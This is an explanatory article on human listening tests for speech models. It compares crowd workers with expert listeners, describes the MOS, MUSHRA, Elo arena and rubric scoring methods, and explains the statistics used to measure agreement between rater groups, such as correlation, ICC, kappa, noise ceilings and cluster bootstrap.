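# Consistency between crowd workers and expert listeners in human evaluation of speech models

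## Who rates speech models, and on what scales

Speech models produce or process speech. Text-to-speech systems read text aloud, speech enhancement systems remove noise from recordings, neural codecs compress a voice into very few bits and rebuild it, and conversational speech-to-speech models answer a spoken question with a spoken reply. Automatic measures of speech quality exist, but developers still rank these systems largely by asking people to listen and give scores.

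A developer who wants such scores can ask a few specialists for careful ratings or collect many quick ones from strangers online. For the listening test in *LILAC* (2026), which introduces a neural speech codec, forty anonymous online listeners each completed a scored session for $3.42, about $137 in total. The first panel behind *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of an open collection of audio-quality ratings, had 26 members in two laboratories, one in Germany and one in the United States, with an average of 12.7 years of professional audio experience. Few developers can assemble a panel like that for every new version of a model, so they need to know whether cheap ratings would lead them to the same decisions as expensive ones, such as which system to release or whether a new version improves on the last.

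### Kinds of rater

Papers tend to divide raters into "experts" and "the crowd", and each word covers several sorts of people.

A crowd worker takes paid tasks through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, and listens on their own equipment, wherever they are. Researchers never meet the workers, so they filter them by their record. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) admitted only workers with a success rate above 97% and at least 100 completed tasks. On Prolific, it also required English as a first language and excluded people who reported hearing difficulties or a cochlear implant. The workers then took a hearing test that involved picking out spoken digits from noise.

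A naive listener in a laboratory may know no more about audio than a crowd worker does, but the experimenters choose the room and the headphones. *Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015) reports that the organisers of the Blizzard Challenge, a recurring comparison of text-to-speech systems, seated fifty paid native speakers of English in sound-isolated booths for the 2013 challenge.

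Students and in-house staff are harder to classify. Universities recruit students and companies recruit staff because they are at hand, and their skills vary a good deal. The second panel in *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* came from undergraduate courses in telecommunications and music production. The music students had ear training, and the researchers gave all the students listener training, but none had taken this kind of test before. Some recruited panels fall between students and crowd workers. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) hired native speakers of Hindi and Tamil through recruitment agencies, demonstrated the task on calls and had them rate five pilot samples before the hundred that counted.

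Trained audio assessors have practice in judging sound quality itself. In a text it has since withdrawn, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, defined expert listeners as people with recent, extensive experience of assessing sound quality, particularly of the type under study (ITU, 1990). The ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) is more demanding. However experienced they are, assessors must show two measurable skills: discrimination, the ability to hear differences between test items, and reliability, the ability to give the same item nearly the same score when it is repeated.

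Domain professionals, such as linguists, phoneticians (who study speech sounds) and speech clinicians, know speech rather than audio. A phonetician may notice that a synthetic voice stresses the wrong syllable but have no practice at hearing the faint metallic ringing from a codec, while an audio engineer may hear the ringing and miss the misplaced stress. If a paper calls both of them "experts", readers have to guess which faults each was likely to hear.

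A comparison of experts with a crowd can therefore reflect up to four differences between the groups. They may differ in training and in motivation, since a crowd worker paid by the task gains from finishing fast, while a specialist may care about the result. Their equipment and surroundings usually differ too, as does the number of raters. One unusual rating shifts the average of a small panel more than that of a large one. If nine people give a recording 4 out of 5 and one gives it 1, the average is 3.7; with 199 people giving it 4 and one giving it 1, the average is 3.985. The ITU's *General methods for the subjective assessment of sound quality* (2019) sets the usual minimum at ten expert or twenty non-expert listeners, on the view that each expert rating carries more information.

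Several of these differences occur together in the Blizzard Challenge, which collected ratings from fifty paid listeners in booths, and from 92 volunteers and 52 speech experts recruited online. The experts took the test over the internet, with no control over their headphones or native language, so they differed from the paid listeners in expertise, equipment, surroundings and possibly mother tongue. The volunteers are a cleaner comparison for the experts because they also listened at home on their own equipment. The untrained paid listeners had better listening conditions than the experts, though anyone who read only the labels would probably assume the opposite.

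### Four ways of scoring

Raters also answer different questions on different scales. Three ITU standards cover much of the older practice. P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), describes laboratory tests. P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), adapts listening tests to online workers and presents them as a complement to laboratory tests. BS.1534 (2015), which defines skilled assessors by their discrimination and reliability, sets the rules for MUSHRA, a side-by-side test.

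In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, listeners rate one recording at a time on a five-point scale: 1 for bad, 2 for poor, 3 for fair, 4 for good and 5 for excellent. The MOS is the average of these ratings. If five listeners give a synthetic voice 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3, its MOS is 3.8. The task needs almost no explanation, which suits untrained raters. But listeners can compare each recording only with their memory and whatever else they have heard in the test. They also tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale however good the recordings are, so a 3.8 in a test of poor systems indicates lower quality than a 3.8 in a test of excellent ones. Varadhan and colleagues add that MOS tests often fail to separate systems of similar quality.

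In MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor", listeners compare versions of the same sentence side by side. They can play the labelled original recording and switch freely between the systems under test. The unlabelled versions also include the original (the hidden reference) and two anchors, which are copies of the original with all sound removed above 3.5 kHz and 7 kHz respectively. Listeners score each version from 0 to 100, on a scale whose twenty-point bands have the same five labels as the MOS scale. One listener might give the hidden reference 100, codec A 78, codec B 62, the 7 kHz anchor 45 and the 3.5 kHz anchor 20. In the *LILAC* test, each of the forty listeners gave 72 scores, one for each of nine clips in eight versions (five codecs, two anchors and the hidden reference).

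Experimenters also use the hidden items to identify unreliable raters. Under the ITU rules for MUSHRA, they drop anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 in more than 15% of the test items. They also drop anyone who scores the 7 kHz anchor above 90 that often, unless so many raters do so that the anchor itself seems too mildly degraded. The rules recommend experienced listeners, clips of about ten seconds and no more than twelve versions at a time. They also warn that a test may be invalid if most scores fall between 80 and 100, and list naive assessors as one likely cause. The ITU designed the test for experienced listeners, but *LILAC* gave it to forty paid strangers, and much current work on speech models also relies on raters like these.

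MUSHRA suits codecs, where the output should match the input exactly. Text-to-speech has no single correct output, because a sentence can be read naturally in many ways. Varadhan and colleagues argue that the visible human reference leads raters to mark down good synthetic speech for sounding different from it. In their Hindi test, the best system scored 68 and the human recording scored 84. When listeners compared the same system with the human recording in blind pairs, on a scale from −3 to +3, the system trailed by only 0.10.

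An arena evaluation drops the scale altogether. Raters hear two anonymous outputs and choose the better one, and a formula turns the pile of choices into a ranking. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, used this method for conversational speech-to-speech models. Their raters heard the user's spoken request and two replies, picked the reply that did better on a named ability, and briefly gave a reason. The ranking came from the Elo system, which chess players know. Every model starts at 1000 points. Before each comparison the formula gives the probability that model A will beat model B, given their current ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

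$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the rater has chosen, A's rating changes by

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ sets how far a single result can move a rating. Du and colleagues chose a small value, $K = 4$, to limit the influence of noisy judgements.

Suppose model A is rated 1040 and model B is rated 1000. The expected score for A is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.1})$, or about 0.557. If the rater prefers A, A's rating rises by $4 \times (1 - 0.557)$, about 1.8 points, to 1041.8. If the rater prefers B, A's rating falls by $4 \times 0.557$, about 2.2 points, to 1037.8. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than an expected win does, and two models with equal ratings exchange exactly two points. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A 100-point lead corresponds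 to an expected win rate of about 64% for the stronger model, but it doesn't measure whether either model is good.

A rubric score is the share of a list of yes-or-no criteria that a response meets. Du and colleagues used seven to nine criteria per response. Some applied to every response, such as grammatical correctness. Others covered one area of ability, such as clarity of emotion in the voice, and the most specific applied to a single conversation. A language model drafted the conversation-specific criteria, and trained annotators corrected them. In a hypothetical conversation, a caller sounds frightened about a medical result. If the spoken reply meets six of eight criteria, failing "recognises the caller's fear" and "speaks in a calm tone", it scores 0.75, or 75 out of 100. The model's overall score is the average over all test conversations.

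A developer can tell from the rubric's list of criteria which fault to repair, but not from a mean opinion score (MOS) of 3.8. However, every criterion has equal weight, so a missed emotion lowers the score no more than a grammar slip, and the people who write the rubric decide in advance what counts as quality. Their questions supply some of the expertise that listeners would otherwise need. This might help untrained raters score more like specialists than they would on an open scale, although they still have to hear tone of voice correctly to judge it.

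### Validity, repeatability and level

Any of these scores can lack validity or reliability. *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* (Naderi, Hoßfeld and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions, in which a test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure and reliable if it gives stable results when repeated. Because "reliability" can also mean agreement among the raters within a single test, "repeatability" is a clearer word for whether a fresh set of raters of the same kind would produce the same scores.

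A listening test can be repeatable without being valid, or valid without being repeatable. If several hundred people with cheap laptop speakers judge whether a codec preserves the high frequencies of a voice, they will hear no difference, because their speakers barely reproduce those frequencies. A new group of several hundred will hear no difference either, so the result is highly repeatable but wrong. Three phoneticians with studio headphones may be listening for the right thing, but replacing one of them could change the ranking.

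Validity also depends on how the question is worded. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), researchers randomly divided Prolific listeners into two groups and played them pairs of voices in the same customer-service calls. One group answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" The answers diverged, though neither group was careless or poorly equipped. A company that asked which voice sounded human could measure that accurately and still not learn which voice its callers would like.

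Two groups of raters can also agree on the scores themselves or only on the order of the systems. Suppose experts give three systems MOS values of 2.1, 2.9 and 3.6, and a crowd gives the same systems 2.7, 3.5 and 4.2. Both groups rank the systems in the same order, but the crowd scores each one 0.6 points higher. This offset doesn't matter to a developer who wants to pick the best system, but it misleads one who releases anything above 4, because the third system passes with the crowd and fails with the experts. Comparing last year's expert scores with this year's crowd scores would also make unchanged systems appear to have improved.

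Suppose that experts give three systems scores of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, and the crowd gives them 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4. The score levels are almost identical, but the ranking is reversed. A simple adjustment can correct an offset between the groups if some recordings have scores from both, but it cannot correct a difference in ranking. When the rankings differ, either the groups disagree about which system is better or the differences are too small for either group to hear. A claim that crowd and expert scores "agree" is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows whether it refers to score levels or rankings.

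### Whose judgement is the reference

Studies of crowd ratings commonly check them against a laboratory test or an expert panel and treat any difference as the crowd's error. Laboratories are a reasonable reference because they offer quiet and good headphones, which make small differences audible and let other laboratories repeat the procedure. Naderi and colleagues also use laboratory scores as their reference, but for a more modest reason. Laboratory tests are the most widely used method for assessing speech quality, so their results can serve as a "gold standard" even though they carry some uncertainty.

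The ITU makes a stronger case for experts in its general guidance on sound quality. It argues that some ordinary listeners become experts after long exposure to a system's faults, so a test with experts gives a better and quicker indication of how people will judge the system in the long run. It acknowledges the objections that non-experts may represent the population better and that experts may be too critical.

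That argument is persuasive for codec artefacts, because a listener who has once noticed the ringing tends to keep noticing it, but it is much weaker for matters of taste. The ITU was writing about the quality of reproduced sound, and its reasoning gives no grounds to expect that customers who talk to a voice assistant for years will come to agree with a phonetician about which voice is pleasant. Wester and colleagues warn researchers who recruit listeners from their own speech laboratories that these experts' preferences may differ from those of the general public.

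People listen to synthetic speech in kitchens and on trains, through poor loudspeakers, and laboratories deliberately exclude these conditions. Naderi and colleagues describe this as a loss of ecological validity, meaning that the test situation no longer resembles normal use. Crowd workers, with their own devices and background noise, come closer to it. The choice of listeners also limits how far results generalize. Under the ITU rules for MUSHRA, a result is, in principle, valid only for the precise group of experienced listeners who took part. Adding more such listeners allows the result to cover experienced listeners in general, but extending it to everyone else requires a further assumption.

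Crowd workers are still an imperfect sample of the public. Naderi and colleagues found no reliable reports on the diversity of crowd workers, their devices and their surroundings that would justify calling a standard crowd test representative. Quality filters narrow the group further. The listeners in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* all lived in the United States, spoke English natively and reported no hearing difficulties. The study also excluded mobile devices, so they all listened on a computer. Callers to a customer-service line include people who are hard of hearing and people speaking their second language, and they listen over a phone.

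The right reference listeners depend on how the score will be used. An engineer checking whether compression damages a signal has good reason to trust trained listeners in a quiet room. A company choosing a voice for its call centre wants the opinion of its callers. If a specialist panel ranks the candidate voices differently from a large and attentive crowd, the company should at least consider that the specialists may be judging something other than what its callers care about.

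## How agreement between groups of raters is measured

When a crowd and an expert panel rate the same systems, each group produces a list of average scores. Most papers on speech quality compare the two lists using two correlations and an error measure. The error depends on whether one group scores higher overall than the other, but the correlations do not, so the same two lists can agree perfectly by correlation and poorly by error.

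| System | Experts | Crowd | Crowd minus experts | Crowd after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| C | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| D | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| E | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

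Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two groups' scores for system $i$, and the bars mark averages. The value of $r$ ranges from −1 to 1. The crowd's score is always 2.4 plus half the experts' score, so the points lie exactly on a line and $r = 1$, even though the groups give no system the same score. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the systems' ranks, so it depends only on their order, and it is also 1 here. It is a coarse measure with five systems, because without ties it cannot take any value between 0.9 and 1. If the crowd swapped the top two systems, it would drop to 0.9.

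Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical distance between the paired scores, in scale points:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$$

The squared differences in the table average 0.82, so the RMSE is about 0.91, almost a whole point on a five-point scale.

A first-order mapping fits the straight line that best converts one group's scores into the other's. In this case the line doubles the crowd's score and subtracts 4.8, which reduces the RMSE to 0. Subtracting only the average offset of 0.8 would leave an RMSE of 0.42, because the crowd's scores also span a narrower range than the experts'. After a least-squares mapping, the remaining RMSE always equals the standard deviation of the experts' scores times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. It therefore expresses the Pearson correlation in scale points and adds no independent evidence of agreement.

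In real data, a linear mapping does not always reduce the error much. Naderi and colleagues compared crowd and laboratory scores on three sets of degraded speech. Mapping cut the RMSE from 0.485 to 0.169 in one set, but only from 0.324 to 0.316 and from 0.320 to 0.318 in the other two. Most of the gap in the first set came from differences in level and slope, but a linear mapping could not correct most of the gap in the others.

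Even a perfect mapping does not make the invented crowd as informative as the experts, because stretching the scores also stretches their noise. The average of $n$ votes has a standard error (its typical distance from the value that endless votes would give) of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of single votes. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 in both groups and each system gets 25 votes from each group. The difference between two systems' averages then has a standard error of 0.28. Neighbouring systems are 0.6 apart for the experts, about twice the standard error, but only 0.3 apart for the crowd, about equal to it. The crowd needs 100 votes per system to separate them as clearly as the experts do, four times as many, because its gaps are half as large.

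### Where the variation in scores comes from

Correlation and RMSE compare finished averages. To find out how trustworthy those averages are, statisticians divide the variation in single ratings among its sources. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, write the score that rater $j$ gives to item $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

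where $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is how much better or worse than average the item is, and $r_j$ is the rater's habit of scoring high or low. The last term, $e_{ij}$, holds everything else. It mixes two different things: a slip of attention, and an interaction, meaning that this rater really does like this item more than other raters do. If each rater scores each item only once, no analysis can separate the two. Asking raters to score some recordings twice makes it possible.

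Each term has a variance: $\sigma_s^2$ for items, $\sigma_r^2$ for raters and $\sigma_e^2$ for the rest. The example here uses invented but realistic values of $\sigma_s^2 = 0.20$, $\sigma_r^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0.80$. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), which tested automatic adjustment of sound to spoken or written requests, found variances of 0.247 between requests, 0.281 between participants and 0.787 for the rest.

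The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items. It has two main forms:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With the invented variances, the agreement form gives 0.20/1.25 = 0.16 and the consistency form gives 0.20/1.00 = 0.20. The agreement form counts a harsh rater's low scores as error. The consistency form does not, because marking every item down by half a point leaves their order unchanged. Consistency is therefore enough for a developer choosing the best of five voices, but a developer who releases any voice scoring above 4 needs agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise reporting both whenever raters differ in level. Papers that report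 only Cronbach's alpha, another common coefficient, have reported consistency, because alpha ignores differences in level, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out.

The same formulas apply when each "rater" is a whole panel. Treating the experts and the crowd in the table as two raters gives a consistency ICC of 0.80, an agreement ICC of 0.52 and a Pearson correlation of 1. The consistency ICC is below 1 because the crowd's scores are less spread out than the experts', and the agreement ICC is lower still because the crowd also gives higher scores on average. A paper could report any of these three values as "agreement" without making a calculation error.

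### What averaging does

Nobody bases a decision on one rating. If $k$ raters score each item, averaging divides the rater and noise variances by $k$ and leaves the item variance alone. Applied to the consistency ICC, this gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average, $R_k$, from the reliability of one rater, $R_1$:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.20, a panel of 5 such raters has a reliability of about 0.56, and a panel of 25 has about 0.86. Reaching 0.90 takes 36 raters. The gain from each added rater shrinks quickly, but a large enough panel is reliable even when its individual raters are not.

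Readers should therefore check whether a published reliability is for one rater or for an average of several. *ParsVoice* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery, 2025), a study of Persian text-to-speech, reports agreement of 0.418 between single listeners' naturalness ratings and a reliability of 0.819 for the average of seven listeners, both from the same ratings.

Comparisons between panels of different sizes mislead in the same way. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) examined ratings of text from three experts and five crowd workers per item. For coherence, one expert was more reliable than one crowd worker (0.559 against 0.493), and three experts were more reliable than three crowd workers. The average of the five crowd ratings was still more reliable than the average of the three expert ratings (0.829 against 0.792), because it included more raters. A developer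 who will buy five crowd ratings for every three expert ones may reasonably compare the panels as they are, but that comparison doesn't show that crowd workers judge coherence better.

The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If most of a crowd listens on cheap laptop speakers, adding listeners does not reduce the error they share. The reliability of the average rises towards 1, but the average stays just as far from the experts' judgement.

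### The ceiling that noise puts on correlation

Noise also limits how well two panels can correlate. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the average scores from two panels. Each is a true panel opinion, $T$, plus leftover noise: $X = T_X + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = T_Y + \varepsilon_Y$. If the two noises are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, the top half of the correlation formula, but they do inflate the variances in the bottom half. Since reliability is the share of a panel's variance that comes from its true opinion, $\text{Var}(X) = \text{Var}(T_X)/R_X$, and likewise for $Y$. Substituting gives

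$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

Even if the two panels hold identical opinions, so that $r_{T_X T_Y} = 1$, their scores will correlate at only $\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$ on average. For example, scores from panels of 5 and 25 raters drawn from the same pool, with reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.86, will correlate at about 0.69. A study that compared five experts with 25 crowd workers and found this correlation might report moderate agreement even though the two groups held identical opinions.

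In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of second-language speaking, one rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.371 and the average of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between one trained rater and the 80-rater average, close to the measured 0.62.

Researchers can also rearrange the formula and divide an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$ to estimate how well the underlying opinions agree. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), two sets of expert ratings of counselling sessions correlated at 0.57, which the correction raised to about 0.86. Any error in the reliabilities distorts this estimate. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize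 correlations* simulated psychological tests whose true correlation was 0.80 and obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. It is safer to report the raw correlation next to the ceiling, so readers can see the gap between them.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling, which is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach with the listeners' average ratings. The method allows for the fact that speech clips rarely have equal numbers of ratings and that listeners disagree more about some clips than others. It divides the variance of each clip's ratings by the number of ratings to get the noise in that clip's average. It then averages this noise over all clips, subtracts the result from the variance of the clip averages, and divides by that same variance. The square root of this number is the ceiling. Without the square root,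 the number estimates how well the test would correlate with a repeat of itself. The paper recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

Agreement between listeners varies widely across collections of speech ratings. When Cumlin split the listeners of the BVCC collection into two halves, the halves' average ratings for each clip correlated at 0.80. For the SOMOS collection, the correlation was 0.30, even though SOMOS has about 18 ratings per clip and BVCC has 8. An expert panel that correlated at 0.30 with half of the SOMOS listeners would agree with them as well as the other half does.

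Some studies measure reliability by comparing a random half of the raters with the whole pool. Cumlin finds that this inflates the result, because the half is part of the pool. For SOMOS, this method gives 0.72, while comparing two separate halves gives 0.30. Anyone who uses the inflated figure as a ceiling for agreement between experts and crowd will set the ceiling far too high and mistake ordinary noise for disagreement between the two groups.

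### Clips, systems and narrow ranges

Two groups that disagree about individual recordings may still agree closely about systems, mostly because a system's score averages over more ratings. In the earlier example, the item variance of 0.20 might consist of 0.12 between systems and 0.08 between clips of the same system, with the noise still at 0.80. If five raters score each clip, the clip averages have a reliability of 0.56, and two such panels will correlate at 0.56 clip by clip. Averaging over 20 clips per system reduces the clip variance to 0.004 and the noise, spread over 100 ratings, to 0.008. The reliability is then 0.124/0.132, so the same two panels correlate at 0.94 on system scores.

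This calculation treats the hundred ratings as independent. If the same five people rate all 20 clips and one of them dislikes a particular synthetic voice, averaging over clips will not remove the effect of that dislike.

*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) describes an extreme case from machine translation, in which the automatic measure BLEU correlates above 0.9 with human judgement for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments of text. A system-level correlation is the right figure for deciding which model to release, but not for deciding whether crowd ratings can identify individual bad recordings.

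A system's average score is less reliable when it comes from few clips. In the 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition to predict listeners' scores, many systems had one or two clips in the test set. *Using Rater and System Metadata to Explain Variance in the VoiceMOS Challenge* (2022) found one system that averaged 3.875 on its single test clip and 2.504 on its 28 training clips.

The spread of quality among the systems matters just as much. A panel of 25 with an item variance of 0.20 and leftover noise of 0.032 has a reliability of 0.86. If a developer drops the weak systems and tests only the best, so that the item variance falls to 0.02, the reliability falls to 0.02/0.052, or 0.38, even though the raters are as careful as before. The expected correlation with a second panel just like them falls to the same value. Statisticians call this range restriction. A study can also report a high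 correlation between experts and crowd simply by including a few terrible systems, since everyone can tell terrible from good. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes the usual calculation for text summaries on the same grounds, because it gives credit for ordering pairs of systems that nobody would confuse.

In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) found the effect in real tests of text-to-speech. They reran crowd-sourced MOS tests from the previous year at Google, and the scores from the two runs correlated at 0.956. The correlation was lower for the difference in score between the two systems that a developer had wanted to compare, which were usually close in quality. It was 0.835 by Pearson and 0.596 by Spearman. When they paired each system with a random partner instead, the correlations rose to 0.945 and 0.893.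 Developers nearly always want to compare systems of similar quality, so they should expect a correlation closer to 0.835 than to 0.956.

Cumlin's ceilings follow the same pattern. In NISQA, a set of 2,500 rated speech clips, the ceiling is 0.954 over all clips and 0.816 over the clean ones, which presumably differ less in quality. A narrow range of scores lowers correlation but does not affect RMSE in the same way, because RMSE is not divided by the spread of the scores. Any comparison of good systems should therefore include it. Another option is to run a new test on only the best systems. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) used ratings from separate listening tests on roughly the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6% of 187 systems. Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, so leaving out the weak systems should widen the differences between the strong ones' scores.

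### Choices and categories

Arena choices and yes-or-no rubric criteria have no averages to correlate at the level of a single judgement. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two raters agree, but two people who answer at random will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater gave each answer at their usual rate regardless of the item. Suppose two raters agree on 86 of 100 rubric judgements. If each says "yes" half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.72. If each says "yes" 90% of the time, $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.22. The second pair may be just as attentive, but when nearly every response meets a criterion, their agreement is little evidence that they can spot the ones that don't.

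Cohen's kappa handles two raters and, in its basic form, treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as badly as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It accepts any number of raters and gaps in the data, and it can weigh disagreements by their size:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. In the examples here, disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings. If two raters score four clips 2 and 3, 3 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 5, $D_o$ is 0.5, $D_e$ is 2.71 and alpha is 0.82. If they score four better clips 4 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 4, and 5 and 5, they again differ by one point on two clips, so $D_o$ is still 0.5, but $D_e$ drops to 0.57 and alpha to 0.13.

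Range restriction also affects alpha. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, four experts rated a small shared set of sessions. Their ratings were within one point of each other in 94% of comparisons, but alpha was only 0.24, which the paper attributes to the narrow spread of the sessions.

Alpha is a poor way to compare experts with a crowd if the analyst computes it over all the raters together. A low value could mean that the two groups disagree, or only that crowd workers disagree among themselves. Computing alpha within each group first shows how noisy that group's ratings are. The analyst can then measure agreement between the groups by comparing their averages or majority choices and interpreting the result relative to the noise ceiling.

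### Checking a pooled score

Many evaluations combine ratings from several sources, such as MTurk and an in-house team, into a single score. Pooling does not distort comparisons between systems if the groups differ only by a constant offset and every system has the same mix of raters. If the mix varies, the offset biases the comparison. Suppose a crowd gives two equally good systems 3.6 and experts give both 3.0. If system A has 80 crowd ratings and 20 expert ones, and system B has the reverse, the pooled scores are 3.48 and 3.12, a difference due entirely to the mix of raters. The simplest safeguard is to report each source's score and number of ratings beside the pooled score.

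Anchors that every group of raters scores make the groups' score levels comparable. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, saw MOS levels drift between repeated crowd tests and removed the drift by subtracting the score each crowd gave to a hidden reference. For larger tests, they suggest using anchors and fitting a mapping to them. One anchor can correct only an offset, while correcting a compressed scale takes at least two anchors that are well apart in quality. The correction carries over to the systems under test only if the groups treat the anchors' faults as they treat the systems' faults. For example, speech with the high frequencies removed may be a good anchor for a codec test without showing how a crowd and a panel of phoneticians differ over misplaced emphasis.

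The central check is whether the sources disagree about particular systems. Analysts look for this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates some effects for their own sake and treats others, such as those of individual listeners, as random draws from a larger population:

$$y = \mu + \text{system} + \text{source} + (\text{system}\times\text{source}) + \text{listener} + \text{clip} + (\text{listener}\times\text{system}) + e$$

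The source term accounts for a constant offset between the crowd workers' and experts' ratings. The system-by-source interaction measures how far each group's ratings of a system depart from what that offset alone would predict. If the interaction is large, the pooled score averages two different opinions of the system, and its value depends on how many people the developer recruited from each group.

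*Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026) used a similar model to compare listener groups defined by age and hearing across processing conditions, with random effects for listener and source recording. The researchers also tried to let each listener respond differently to each condition, but they did not have enough data to estimate this, so they left the term out. Without it, the strong preferences of a few listeners can be mistaken for a difference between groups. The similar model in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* does include a term for each listener's response to each system.

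*Using Rater and System Metadata to Explain Variance in the VoiceMOS Challenge* suggests that certain raters may prefer certain systems. A predictor's error did not fall when it was given only the system that made a clip or only the group of raters that judged it. Giving it both cut the squared error from 0.273 to 0.202.

A significant interaction between rater source and system does not necessarily mean that the sources rank the systems differently. The experts and crowd in the opening table rank all five systems identically, but a large enough test would find an interaction because the crowd's gaps between systems are half as wide. Each source's scores show whether the order changes or only the spacing. A non-significant result is even weaker evidence about whether the sources agree. With two systems and two equal sources, detecting a disagreement of a given size between the sources takes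 four times as many ratings as detecting a pooled difference of that size between the systems, so a test just large enough to rank the systems will usually miss an interaction that matters. Reporting the interaction with its confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) is more useful, because readers can check whether that range includes a disagreement big enough to change the decision.

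All these estimates depend on accurate standard errors, but the usual formula $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ assumes that ratings are independent. Ratings from one person are correlated, because a harsh listener is harsh every time. In the invented variances, the rater's habits account for 0.25 of a total variance of 1.25, a share of 0.20. If 50 listeners each rate 20 clips from one system, the 1,000 ratings are only as informative as about 208 independent ones ($1000/(1 + 19 \times 0.20)$), so the true standard error is about 2.2 times what the usual formula gives.

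Camp and colleagues reran 113 crowd-sourced listening tests with the same questions and recordings, using about 1,000 clips per test and one rating per clip. On average, a MOS changed by 0.068 between the two runs. The usual standard errors implied a change of 0.024, too small by a factor of 2.83. For A/B tests, in which listeners compare two recordings directly on a scale from −3 to +3, the factor was 1.67. If errors are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true score about half the time for MOS and about three quarters of the time for A/B tests. Many differences that developers call significant based on such intervals would not replicate in a second run.

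Camp and colleagues addressed this by resampling raters. An ordinary bootstrap draws ratings at random from the data, with replacement, thousands of times, and uses the spread of the resulting averages as the standard error. A cluster bootstrap draws whole listeners, each with all of their ratings. The cluster bootstrap predicted a movement of 0.069 for MOS and 0.045 for A/B tests, against observed values of 0.068 and 0.050. When Camp and colleagues shuffled the ratings into random clusters of the same sizes, the estimates returned to the earlier, misleading values, so the correction was capturing real habits of individual listeners. The method was accurate on average but much less informative about any single test. For MOS, the clustered standard errors correlated at only 0.28 with how far each test moved.

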